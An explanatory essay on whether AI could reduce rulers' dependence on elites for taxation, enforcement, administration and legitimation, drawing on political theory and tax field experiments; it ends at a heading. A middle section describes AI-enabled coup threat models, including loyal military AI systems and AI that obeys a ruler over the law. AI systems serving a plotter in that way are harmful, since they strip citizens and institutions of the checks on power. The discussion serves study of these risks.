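# Can AI replace the services that elites provide to rulers?

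## What do elites do for a ruler, and why are they paid for it?

A ruler, the person or small group holding final authority in a state, governs through other people. Officials assess taxes, managers run mines and railways, soldiers and police enforce orders, and clergy, chiefs and party bosses persuade the population to cooperate. Such people count as elites when their office, wealth, expertise, armed followers or social standing gives the ruler something hard to get elsewhere. Rulers, especially autocrats, reward them with rents (income or privileges beyond what they would earn without the ruler's favour) and often with a share of power. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do parts of this work. How much it could reduce a ruler's dependence on elites depends on what they supply and whether that work is the reason they are rewarded.

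Villages in North Kivu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, provide unusually detailed evidence of what elites do for rulers. Hundreds of armed groups have governed people there since the 1990s, ranging from local militias and foreign-backed rebels to the Congolese army. In *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, Henn, Marchais and colleagues (2024) used local recollections to reconstruct 249 periods of armed control in 106 villages, lasting about four years on average. Even though the groups had guns, the village's customary chief organised the head tax, a levy on households, in the first year of control in 68% of cases. The chief judged disputes in 23% of cases and held public meetings in 25% to convince villagers that the group deserved their obedience. Chiefs also ran the village administration in about a quarter of cases and recruited fighters in 16%.

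### The services

Chiefs, landlords, town notables and the managers of mines and oilfields bring in the revenue that pays for everything else a ruler wants, and they keep a share of it. A ruler who loses their help still has the right to tax but can't collect the money. *Absolutism and Society in Seventeenth-Century France*, William Beik's 1985 study of Languedoc, includes the tax accounts of the diocese of Toulouse for 1677. The total levy was 317,995 livres, including 24,479 (7.7%) that the diocese had added for fees and local expenses, most of which went directly to local notables. Banquets, refreshments and stipends for the representatives at one annual meeting took 5,480 livres, nearly 2% of the total. This was under Louis XIV, the textbook absolute monarch. *The Absolutism of Louis XIV as Social Collaboration* (Beik 2005) describes how historians came to see that even his government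 compromised with powerful elites and shared resources with them.

Tax collection relies on local information about people, property and conditions that is rarely written down, such as whose harvest really failed or which family has a son of fighting age. Headmen, parish clergy and junior officials have this information. Without them, a ruler undertaxes people who can hide their wealth, overtaxes those who can't, and hears of trouble late.

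Ministers, engineers, accountants and staff officers have managerial expertise. If they withhold it, a ruler's orders have little effect or the wrong one. Even rulers backed by a state need this expertise. In Henn and colleagues' data, the Congolese army and police left village administration to the chief in 77% of their spells, a far higher share than the rebels did. The colonial state had drawn chiefs into its administration long before.

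Soldiers, police and guards provide enforcement, and a ruler can fall within days if they withdraw it. In December 1989 a rally of roughly 100,000 people in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ordered his security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was arrested, given a summary military trial and executed.

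Mobilisation means getting people to turn out, whether to fight, carry loads, march or vote. Legitimation means building legitimacy, the belief among subjects or officials that a ruler has a right to be obeyed. Both usually need an intermediary, meaning a religious, tribal, party or local leader through whom the ruler reaches a population. A ruler without one has to use force or money at every step. In North Kivu, foreign-backed groups relied on chiefs for this more than local militias did. Chiefs recruited for foreign-backed groups in 30% of spells and campaigned for them in 35%, compared with 3% and 10% for local militias, which could appeal to people directly.

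### The principal-agent problem and the two ways of ruling

All of these suppliers have aims of their own, and the ruler cannot watch them all the time, so it is hard for the ruler to get them to act faithfully. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the ruler is the principal and the suppliers are the agents.

Henn and colleagues explain the chief's position with a model that the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986, in which a third party stands between principal and agent. With taxes, the villagers and the chief know what the villagers can afford, but the ruler does not, so the villagers can keep some of it back. The ruler can hire the chief to report what they hide, but this gives the villagers a reason to bribe the chief to stay quiet. If silence is worth ten sacks of grain to them, the ruler may have to make an honest report worth ten sacks to the chief. The ruler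 therefore has to choose between the cost of keeping the chief honest and the loss of whatever villagers hide when nobody reports on them. Anything that improves the ruler's own view of the village reduces that loss and weakens the case for paying the chief. AI could do this, but so can older methods, such as staying in the village long enough to learn what people can afford.

Indirect rule means governing through people like the chief, whose power does not come from the ruler. Direct rule replaces them with salaried officials whom the ruler appoints and can dismiss. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) treats the two as ends of a continuum, depending on how much authority the stronger party delegates to the weaker. The "warrant chiefs" of south-eastern Nigeria fell in between. The British found no centralised rulers there to co-opt, so they appointed chiefs who depended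 on them almost as much as officials would. According to the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change*, these chiefs' power came mainly from the colonial decree that had made them chiefs.

The principal-agent problem remains under direct rule, since a salaried collector can take a bribe as easily as a chief can. But a dismissed collector usually has no land, lineage or following to fall back on.

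To study when armed groups rule directly and when they rule through chiefs, Henn and colleagues scored chiefs' power on 23 items, from whether a chief had gone through the proper enthronement ceremony to whether villagers believed the chief could control the rain. Armed groups left more of the justice and village administration to chiefs with high scores, but a chief's power made no clear difference to taxation or recruitment. These estimates rest on only about 110 spells. The overall link between a chief's power and indirect rule is statistically weak on the main measure, though it is stronger when the researchers predict power from more objective facts such as land ownership and lawful succession.

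Over time, the groups took over the courts, and chiefs held fewer and fewer meetings on their behalf. The groups introduced tolls and levies on mills and markets that they collected themselves, but the chiefs kept collecting their own taxes, slightly more than before. Henn and colleagues interpret this as rulers learning to do without an expensive partner, helped by the chief's earlier efforts to make them acceptable. This is plausible, but it comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed and relies on people's memories of events up to 25 years old. If they are right, a ruler can replace an elite in one service and still depend on the same elite for another.

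Besides learning, the danger of removing elites can help decide whether a ruler keeps them, whatever their services are worth. In colonial Mexico, the Spanish Crown at first relied on local potentates, who kept civil order in return for a share of local revenue. Garfias and Sellars, in *Elite Conflict, Demographic Collapse, and the Transition to Direct Rule*, argue that the collapse of the population then lowered the danger of rebellion and left the potentates less willing and less able to resist. This allowed the Crown to replace them with its own agents and invest in a tax bureaucracy.

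### Whom a ruler has to keep loyal

Political scientists have two main theories of that danger. The first, from Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), separates two problems that every dictator faces. One is authoritarian control, the conflict between those who rule and the majority they exclude. The other is authoritarian power-sharing, the conflict between the dictator and the allies he needs to control that majority. Those allies form the ruling coalition, whose members support the dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to keep the regime going. When Bashar al-Asad inherited Syria in 2000, his coalition consisted of his father's old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the Baath Party. Svolik thinks scholars have paid too much attention to popular uprisings, given that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who fell by unconstitutional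 means after 1946.

Svolik argues that power-sharing is hard because no independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and because either side can always resort to violence. The allies' only effective protection is the threat to replace him. Some dictators, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, gradually eliminate that threat. Stalin after the purges is an example. He still needed officials to run the Soviet Union, but they could no longer credibly threaten him, so elites can lose their leverage even when no machine has replaced their work.

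Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, object that most writers, including Svolik, define power-sharing as dividing the spoils. They argue that a ruler shares power only if he also gives his allies some means of punishing him for breaking the deal, such as guns or control of a legislature's agenda. But an ally who can defend a privilege with guns can also use them to seize power. The criticism fits Svolik's definition better than his argument, which relies heavily on the allies' threat of rebellion. A more serious weakness seems to be that the problems of control and power-sharing are not cleanly separate. Svolik uses Ceaușescu's fall to illustrate the problem of control, yet the crowd won because the army stopped obeying.

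The second theory comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors. A related paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, defines two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people whose support the incumbent needs to stay in power, and corresponds roughly to Svolik's ruling coalition. A leader with a small W can buy each member's support with private goods such as contracts, houses and licences to steal. When W is large, it is cheaper to provide public goods that benefit everybody.

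A coalition member's loyalty depends on W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. A challenger who takes power also needs only W supporters and can choose them from anywhere in S, so a member who defects to the challenger has about a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. If the coalition has 1,000 members and the selectorate has one million, that chance is one in a thousand, and modest pay is enough to keep the member loyal. If the coalition has 400,000 members, the chance rises to two in five, and the leader has to spend more to keep them all loyal.

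The statistical evidence for this idea has not held up well. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the book's main regressions. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated across countries (0.8), so estimating the effect of coalition size requires controlling for democracy. The book's regressions controlled only for the part of the democracy measure that was uncorrelated with coalition size, which credited all the overlap to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for the full measure, 33 of 70 coefficients either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. In one regression, the estimated effect of larger coalitions on government spending changed from positive to negative.

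In *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, Gallagher and Hanson raise a more basic difficulty for dictatorships. They question how useful the two concepts are where formal institutions for transferring power are missing or don't matter. In those cases, nobody can determine the size of W from a constitution. Meng and colleagues add that coalition members in the model receive payments but never gain any hold over the leader, who may drop them in the next round. The reasoning about replaceable supporters still looks sound, but it should not be used to calculate how many people a particular dictator needs.

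### Reasons for payment, and what replacement means

In both theories, rulers pay coalition members mainly for their support, and the members' daily work gets little attention. Assessing whether AI can replace elites requires separating support from work. A ruler may pay an elite because the elite does useful work, could remove the ruler, or could help a rival.

In a discussion of a model of dictators and their viziers, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach gives a case where the first two reasons conflict. Idi Amin ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man. A capable deputy would have been useful, but Amin was so incompetent that the rents needed to keep such a deputy from staging a coup would have exceeded the benefit. The third reason appears in Magaloni (2008), *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, which argues that dictators who cannot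 convince their allies that they will keep their promises are in permanent danger from both the ruling elite and outside rivals, because allies who doubt the promises have reason to join subversive coalitions. Some payments have little to do with work. In Saudi Arabia, according to Meng and colleagues, even ordinary citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of political organisation.

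Automation directly affects only the first reason. A machine that does a provincial governor's paperwork lowers the value of the governor's labour, but does not by itself reduce the danger posed by the governor's cousins in the army or friends across the border. It can reduce the danger indirectly, because the danger sometimes comes from the job itself. A defence minister who can threaten a coup because the job involves dealing directly with troop commanders would lose much of that power along with the post, while a landowner with ten thousand tenants would keep most of his power after losing a government post.

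So "replace" needs a stricter meaning than "can do the job". Three tests define it, and they apply both to a program that estimates harvests from satellite images and to an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

1. Does the system do the task?
2. Does it do so without the cooperation of the same elite?
3. Does it leave that elite less able to harm the ruler?

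Suppose a ruler buys software that works out what each household in a village owes. If the figures are about right, it passes the first test. If it relies on a land register that the chief keeps and can falsify, it fails the second. The ruler wanted a substitute for the chief (something that reduces the need for the chief) but got a complement (something that makes the chief more useful). If the software instead uses satellite images and phone records that the chief does not control, it may still fail the third test, because the chief still has the land, the lineage and the villagers' trust, but has lost a good reason to keep supporting the ruler.

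## How would an AI substitute change the bargain between ruler and elites?

Since 2025 several writers have argued that AI could free rulers from needing other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case most directly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They point out that even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. If AI could do all this work and obeyed only the ruler, he would no longer need anyone's support. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little, because machines would take the strikers' places. He could even replace the allies who had helped him into power.

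In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers took power by force. Discontent spread through so much of society that they ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government. They had the guns but couldn't run the country without the people who had turned against them. Davidson thinks a future junta with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace those people.

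*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plots a coup. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought to function. This dependence on labour is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' work would have little incentive to give them representation.

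Kulveit and colleagues write about whole populations, but their reasoning also applies to officials and managers whose standing comes from their work. Their argument is less reassuring for the ruler than Forethought's, because they expect decision-makers who refuse to delegate to AI to lose out to those who do, until AI is doing so much, so fast, that nobody can oversee it properly. A ruler who replaced his elites with AI might therefore lose control as well.

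### How capable the AI would have to be

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that the AI of early 2025 was far from capable of any of this. They assume systems that outperform the best human experts at public administration, strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. They also assume that robots can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers, and that governments and armies have deployed these systems. That such systems would obey one person is a further assumption. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. They also calculate that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030, if AI by then uses computation as efficiently as the human brain does.

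The case for expecting such systems soon rests mainly on growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Developers have increased the computing power behind their leading models about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better training algorithms add a roughly threefold improvement each year, and refinements after training add another threefold or so. The paper argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years once its cognitive labour rivals humanity's, and lists AI-enabled autocracy among the dangers of such a period.

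MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower where researchers need expensive or slow experiments. By the same logic, a ruler could probably replace his planners and accountants well before the headman who knows whose harvest failed. People and institutions also would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through all of the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elites might therefore have little time to notice that they were losing leverage, let alone respond.

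The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, quoted in Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), wrote in 2023 that AI did not seem to be advancing enough to cause mass joblessness. Past automation took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. Carvalho replies that AI competes for the complex tasks too, so displaced workers may have no such work to move into. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point by contrasting AI with the calculator, which did the arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. AI increasingly does both. This is a good reason not to rely on the industrial revolution as a guide, but it doesn't establish that AI will be able to govern a province, and trends in computing power cannot show when it will.

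Even Davidson thinks an AI-enabled coup is unlikely, putting the chance at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. But that figure covers only coups, and elites could lose much of their leverage without one.

Forethought's report came out about a year before the AI company Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post by a writer outside Forethought, suggests that Mythos makes some routes to a coup more plausible, mainly by reducing the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. This claim is much narrower than Forethought's. A few conspirators might be able to shut down a ministry's computers, but they would still need many people to run the ministry afterwards.

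### A simple model of the bargain

Elites can lose bargaining power long before AI makes people unnecessary. A small model shows why, using numbers invented for illustration. Nobody has estimated the actual values for a real ruler.

Suppose an elite performs a service worth v to the ruler. An AI system could supply a share q of that value, at a cost of c. With the elite, the ruler gets v. With the machine, he gets qv − c. The difference, (1 − q)v + c, is what he gains by using the elite instead of the machine, and he and the elite have to divide it between them. If the elite's bargaining strength secures it a share b of this gain, its rent is

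b[(1 − q)v + c].

This holds as long as qv is at least c. If the machine costs more than it yields, the ruler will never use it. The elite can then ignore the threat, and its rent stays at bv.

Let v be 100 and b be 0.5. Without AI, the rent is 50. If a system can do 80% of the job (q = 0.8) at a cost of 10, the rent falls to 0.5 × (20 + 10), or 15, and the ruler keeps 85 instead of 50. The elite's pay drops by 70% because the ruler could buy the system, even though he hasn't bought it and the elite still does all of the work.

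Forethought in effect argues that q will reach 1 and c will fall close to zero for every service at once. In that case, the rent disappears however hard the elite bargains. But even a system that is clearly worse than the elite can eliminate most of the rent if it is cheap and the ruler can use it without the elite's help. Variations on the example show that both conditions matter a lot.

| Case | Ruler's return without the elite | Gain from using the elite | Elite's rent |
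|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| AI does 80% of the job at a cost of 10 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| The same AI does only 20% without the elite's records | 10 | 90 | 45 |
| AI does 80% of the job at a cost of 40 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Elite and AI together produce 150 after costs, and AI alone does 20% of the original job at a cost of 10 | 10 | 140 | 70 |

The case with the missing records represents a chief who keeps the land register. A tax program may be 80% accurate in a demonstration, but the q that matters in the bargain is what the program can do after the chief has locked the register away. Here q is 20%, so the chief keeps nearly all of his rent. If the program makes a cooperative chief much more productive, as in the last row, he ends up with more than he had before the program existed.

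The price of AI depends on who supplies it. Carvalho expects a few companies to control a large part of the world's cognitive labour, and warns that they could deny a country access to critical applications, which would be equivalent to a national strike. A company in that position can charge the ruler 40 where a competitive market would have charged 10, so the old elite's rent recovers from 15 to 30. The company also becomes a new elite, since it has something the ruler can't easily get elsewhere.

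### When AI replaces some elites and not others

The formula treats each service separately, but a ruler usually needs several at once. An army without revenue soon stops fighting, and tax demands without enforcement go unpaid. In the extreme case, a ruler needs five services, together worth 100, and the failure of any one makes the other four worthless. Each provider can then wreck the whole arrangement, and so can the ruler. If all six therefore split the 100 equally, each gets 16.7.

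If AI takes over the services one by one, at a cost of 5 each, the elites who remain gain until AI replaces them too. After the first replacement, 95 is left for five parties, or 19 each. After the fourth, the total cost is 20, and the ruler and the last elite split the remaining 80, getting 40 each. Four elites have lost everything, but the fifth has more than doubled its income and is the only one the ruler still depends on. If AI then replaces the fifth as well, that elite's income drops from 40 to nothing and the ruler keeps 75.

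Few real services are this tightly linked. When services are independent, replacing four providers doesn't change what the fifth can demand. The armed groups of North Kivu took over the courts but left chiefs collecting their own taxes, which suggests that a ruler can separate at least some services from others. Still, a general is in an excellent bargaining position if troops are the one thing the ruler can't automate.

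Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that full automation won't happen overnight, but they argue that a plotter doesn't need it, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for 10% of a country's military AI systems to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. This may well be right about seizing power, but a small loyal force doesn't help much with governing afterwards, which is where the officers in Ghana ran into trouble. It might protect a ruler from his elites while leaving him just as dependent on them for revenue and administration.

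### Paying elites not to rebel

Besides stopping work, the only threat considered so far, some elites could try to take the ruler's place. Suppose one of them has a 0.3 chance of seizing a prize worth 100 and loses nothing if the attempt fails. The attempt is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the ruler has to offer about 30 to deter it.

Before AI, the elite's rent of 50 was more than enough to make loyalty more attractive than a coup, and the ruler may never have noticed that he was paying for safety as well as the service. With AI, the service alone would justify a rent of only 15, but at that rent the elite would do better by attempting a coup. In practice the ruler can cut the rent only to about 30, so AI saves him about 20 rather than the 35 the formula gave.

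The ruler could instead try to make rebellion less attractive. If the elite loses 20 through prison or confiscation when a plot fails, the attempt is worth only 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, hardly more than the elite's work now earns. Automation might also make a defence minister's plot less likely to succeed, because his power comes from his post. But it could make a landowner more willing to rebel, since he has less to lose by joining a plot once he has lost his office.

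Oil gives a rough idea of what happens when a ruler's income requires little work from his subjects. Von Knebel, who reviews research on democracy, notes that the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian despite their wealth, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry about states that live on AI profits. But Saudi Arabia provides public jobs for ordinary citizens, which suggests that a government that hardly needs its people's labour can still find it worthwhile to pay them to stay quiet. Rulers with AI revenue might do the same, unless AI also made it much cheaper to suppress people than to pay them.

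### Evidence from earlier changes in what rulers needed

If rulers share power with people because they need them, power-sharing should have spread when rulers came to need more people. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that it did. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments wanted mass armies and higher taxes to pay for them. Leaders found large armies easier to raise if they extended political rights at the same time. In Britain and the United States, owners of capital came to depend on educated workers in the late nineteenth century, which made public schooling more attractive to people in power. Von Knebel admits that schooling was an odd investment for any one factory owner, since it might not pay off for decades and the benefits were widely spread.

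He concludes that the automation of labour, together with the inequality it could bring, threatens democracy more than automated armies or cheaper repression do. Carvalho describes what might follow if capable AI and humanoid robots meant that a country's output and military power no longer depended on the size of its population. Economic and political elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people displaced by machines. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. The elites who do well in his scenario are mostly those who own or control AI, while a village chief or provincial governor would probably be among the displaced.

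Carvalho also mentions the samurai, whose position collapsed after Japan's Meiji restoration because conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery could beat the most skilled swordsmen. Technology did make this elite redundant, but the government then needed conscripts instead, and on von Knebel's account mass armies were one reason rulers extended political rights. Military technology has usually changed which people rulers depend on. Forethought and Carvalho predict that rulers will stop depending on people at all, which has no precedent.

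Rights may also outlast the need that produced them. Many European countries ended conscription after the Cold War but kept universal suffrage. Von Knebel argues that democracies survive because they perform better. He cites research finding that democratisation raises GDP per head by about 20%, but worries that AI could erode such advantages, for instance by helping autocrats process information and make decisions.

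Fear may deserve more weight than von Knebel gives it. He chose to study transitions that leaders initiated or helped along, and to leave out revolutions, so his review was likely to emphasise what leaders needed over what they feared. He plays down the fear of revolt partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. That seems a weak test, since the crowd that turned on Ceaușescu didn't need its own guns once the army stopped obeying him. Von Knebel himself quotes Earl Grey, who is supposed to have described British electoral reform as a way "to prevent the necessity of revolution". If rulers made concessions to avoid being overthrown, machines that do people's jobs will not by themselves make those concessions unnecessary.

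### Whether caution and law would hold a ruler back

Even if the technology is possible, sceptics may doubt that anyone would let a ruler use it this way. Armies are cautious about handing decisions to machines, and courts, legislatures and auditors check what governments do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal by default, and that there will be pressure in government and the military to make them follow the law. But they expect competition between armies to make them less cautious, particularly in a crisis. The legal restraint may also be weaker than it looks, since a head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and can make a respectable case that military systems should obey him. Someone has to decide in advance whether a system follows the law or its orders when the two conflict.

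In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, before Mythos, Hadshar said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. She said they may not carry over to a government that runs on large numbers of very fast AI workers. She thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, while elections continued but gradually stopped mattering. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people will use the money to influence policy and public opinion, weakening the institutions that might have slowed the process.

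These replies show that the restraints could fail, not that they will. They also mainly concern democracies. An established autocrat is less constrained by courts, but somebody in his government still has to order the system, install it and supply it with data. Often that will be the official it will replace, and a minister has little reason to speed up a purchase that will cut his own rent from 50 to 15.

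## Can AI assess and collect taxes without local elites?

Taxing a house, a field or a shop involves at least five jobs: finding the property and its owner, valuing it, deciding which owners are worth pursuing, collecting the money, and punishing those who refuse. Chiefs and notables have often done several of these jobs at once, so it is hard to tell which ones a ruler needs them for. Since 2014, economists working with governments in Africa and Central Asia have tested some of the jobs separately, on real taxpayers. They mostly used statistical models, maps on tablets and online forms, which are simpler than today's AI agents.

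### Why rulers let others collect

Before modern bureaucracies, rulers lacked the information and staff to collect taxes directly. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) reports that medieval tax systems set quotas for whole towns and villages by tradition or rule of thumb, and that local nobles administered them.

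Other rulers sold the right to collect taxes. Under this system, called tax farming, a private contractor pays the ruler a fixed sum and keeps whatever he raises above it. The ruler gives up some revenue in return for a predictable income. He also no longer has to worry about lazy collectors, because the contractor bears the loss if too little is collected.

*Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 1994 study by Edgar Kiser, which found that until the early eighteenth century tax farming was normal for customs and excise but rare for land and poll taxes. Customs receipts rose and fell with trade, so a ruler couldn't tell whether a shortfall came from a slump or from theft by officials. A land tax brought in much the same amount every year, which made missing money easier to notice, and rulers usually paid its collectors a wage. Kiser estimates that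 in seventeenth-century England, administration took about 20% of customs revenue when the state ran the customs itself, compared with 8% when it contracted the work out.

If rulers used tax farming because they lacked information, better information should make it less attractive. This fits Margaret Levi's account of Rome, in which provincial elites collected the taxes until Augustus had built an administration that could collect them centrally.

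### Finding and valuing property

When Senegal's national tax administration began its first digital property census in Dakar, the capital, in 2021, it had very little information about the city's property. In the areas studied in *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), it had registered about 15% of owners, and 9% paid. Owners owe a yearly tax on the rent their property earns or could earn, but most rental agreements are informal and few sales reach the official records. Officials therefore visited each building and used their own judgement.

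The census covered over 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods. In 47 neighbourhoods, chosen at random, officials continued to value properties by judgement. In the other 47, an algorithm predicted values from satellite images and features that officials recorded on site. The researchers also ran a version of the algorithm in these neighbourhoods that used only each property's location and built area, both measured remotely. They compared all the results with valuations of 2,289 properties by nationally certified assessors.

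The algorithm that used the officials' notes cut the average gap between the official value and the assessors' value by 45%. The version without the notes cut it by 56%, so a ruler in this position does better without the officials' cooperation. That version had fitted the calibration data less well, but it performed better here because the officials had entered some of the features wrongly.

Expensive properties had been undertaxed the most. The tax code implies a rate of 8.6% of rental value for the most valuable fifth of properties. The officials' valuations produced an effective rate of 1.7%, lower than the 3.8% on the cheapest fifth. The remote algorithm raised the rate on the most valuable fifth to 6.6%.

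Knebelmann and colleagues think that the officials undervalued expensive houses because they didn't know what the houses were worth, not because they were bribed. The officials made the same error when they valued properties from photographs in a test where they had nothing to gain. In the field, meeting the owner made little difference to this pattern. They also valued the same house 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. The government's main difficulty was therefore its officials' ignorance rather than the principal-agent problem, and the researchers estimate that more training or better selection of officials would not have helped much.

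Officials were still better than the algorithm at valuing the cheapest properties. They overvalued them less often, and meeting the owner helped. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to human judgement and using the remote algorithm for the rest. The algorithm also depended on people, because the researchers calibrated it on 4,916 valuations by professional assessors. But a few professionals doing a one-off job have much less leverage than a permanent staff of valuers.

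But it outperformed field officials, not chiefs or landlords with their own followers. These officials only valued property. The treasury, a separate body, delivers the bills and collects the money.

### Knowing whom to visit

The clearest evidence on chiefs as tax collectors comes from Kananga, a city of over a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2018 the provincial government randomly assigned most of the city's 356 neighbourhoods either to agents of the tax ministry or to city chiefs. These chiefs are respected residents, usually nominated by local elders, who settle disputes and organise repairs to roads and bridges. Both kinds of collector spent a month registering every property and then going back to ask for payment. They had the same rules, training and pay, including a bonus averaging 30% of what they handed in. Most households owed about $2 a year, and those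 with more solid houses owed about $9.

Balán and colleagues report that chiefs got 9.5% of owners to pay, compared with 6.3% for the state agents, and raised 44% more revenue. The increase was only about 80 Congolese francs per property, or five US cents, and more than 90% of owners paid nothing whether chiefs or state agents collected.

Chiefs also took more bribes. On most measures, the share of households paying one was 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher under chiefs, although one survey soon after collection found no difference. Nearly all the households that reported bribes had paid them instead of the tax. But chiefs classified houses more accurately than state agents did and were more likely to grant elderly and disabled people their legal exemptions. According to the American Economic Association's *Building state capacity with local elites* (2022), collection by chiefs was 53%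 more cost-effective, and a government would prefer its own agents only if it considered a dollar of bribes 15 times worse than a dollar of lost tax.

A chief might collect more because people trust or fear him, because he lives nearby and visits more often, or because he knows who can and will pay. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a third group of neighbourhoods, where state agents spent half a day with the chief before collecting the tax. They went through the property register line by line, and the chief rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale. The agents then collected without him.

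This one meeting raised compliance by a little over 2 percentage points and revenue by 31%, compared with state agents who had no such help. The agents made no more visits, but they went to different houses, and 38% of them said afterwards that they had visited only those the chief recommended. Chiefs who scored higher on a quiz about randomly chosen residents gave better advice. The chief's authority can't explain these results, because he didn't go with the agents to collect the tax.

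The registration round is further evidence. In that round, every collector had to go from house to house in order and ask each owner for the tax, so knowing whom to visit gave no advantage, and chiefs collected no more than state agents. Chiefs also did not do clearly better where residents trusted them more.

Choosing which households to visit matters because visits cost money. Fewer than half of households got a second visit. After about 20 days in a neighbourhood, the state agents cost the government more than they collected, because the people likely to pay had already done so.

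### Could a model learn what the chief knows?

If the chief's advantage is knowing which households are likely to pay, a predictive model might identify them without him. Balán and colleagues came close to building such a model, although for a different purpose. They identified characteristics of property owners associated with a high rating from the chief, including age, ethnic group, employment and government work. They then used these to predict whom chiefs would have recommended in neighbourhoods where nobody had asked them. Where state agents had worked alone, households with high predicted ratings were more likely to pay, but the agents were no more likely to visit them. With even this crude formula, the agents could probably have chosen better households to visit.

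But it would not have freed the government from chiefs. The formula came from the chiefs' ratings, and the household data came from the researchers' surveys. Most provincial offices still kept their records on paper. The chiefs also had no particular reason to mislead anyone, but a chief might well start recommending his enemies if he knew that his answers would be used to replace him.

Payment records look like a better option. The collectors' handheld printers logged every receipt, so after several campaigns the government would have its own list of who pays and could train a model on it without asking a chief. The model would still predict poorly for newcomers and for anyone whose circumstances had changed since the last campaign. That could be a lot of people in Kananga, where fighting in 2017 had driven many residents out and brought others in.

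The state agents who had consulted a chief still collected less than chiefs did, so half a day of ratings didn't convey everything the chiefs knew. Chiefs also seem to have known when to visit. Receipts show that they collected more later in the day, when people may have had cash. Some of this knowledge comes from living close by. The share of owners who paid fell by 0.3 percentage points for each additional kilometre between a state agent's home and the neighbourhood.

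A state can also reduce its reliance on chiefs by helping its own collectors gain local knowledge, as a trial in Ghana tried to do. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2017 survey of all 216 local governments in the country. In the average district, only 27% of properties had a number on a named street, and collectors delivered only 43% of the tax bills. The researchers then worked with one local government to give randomly chosen collectors a tablet with a map showing each property's exact position. Other collectors got similar bills but no tablet. The trial covered 8,120 homes and businesses, according to J-PAL's *Improving local tax collection through technology in Ghana*.

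Collectors with tablets delivered 27% more bills and brought in 103% more tax. The increase in tax is surprising because the tablets contained no information about who was likely to pay. Dzansi and colleagues' explanation is that collectors used the time they saved to make more and longer visits, learn which owners had money and understood the tax, and concentrate on those owners. In their model of how collectors divide their time, the tablet would have raised collections by 46% if collectors had kept to their old routine and by 77% if they could change it, so part of the 103% remains unexplained.

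The tablet complemented the collector, but it could replace the chief, because the collector was learning for himself what the chief knew. The ruler would then have an employee who holds the local information and can use it to take bribes. Bribes rose slightly, if anything, in the areas with tablets. The ruler would be replacing one intermediary with another who is easier to dismiss, although much of what the collector has learned would leave with him.

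### Choosing firms to audit

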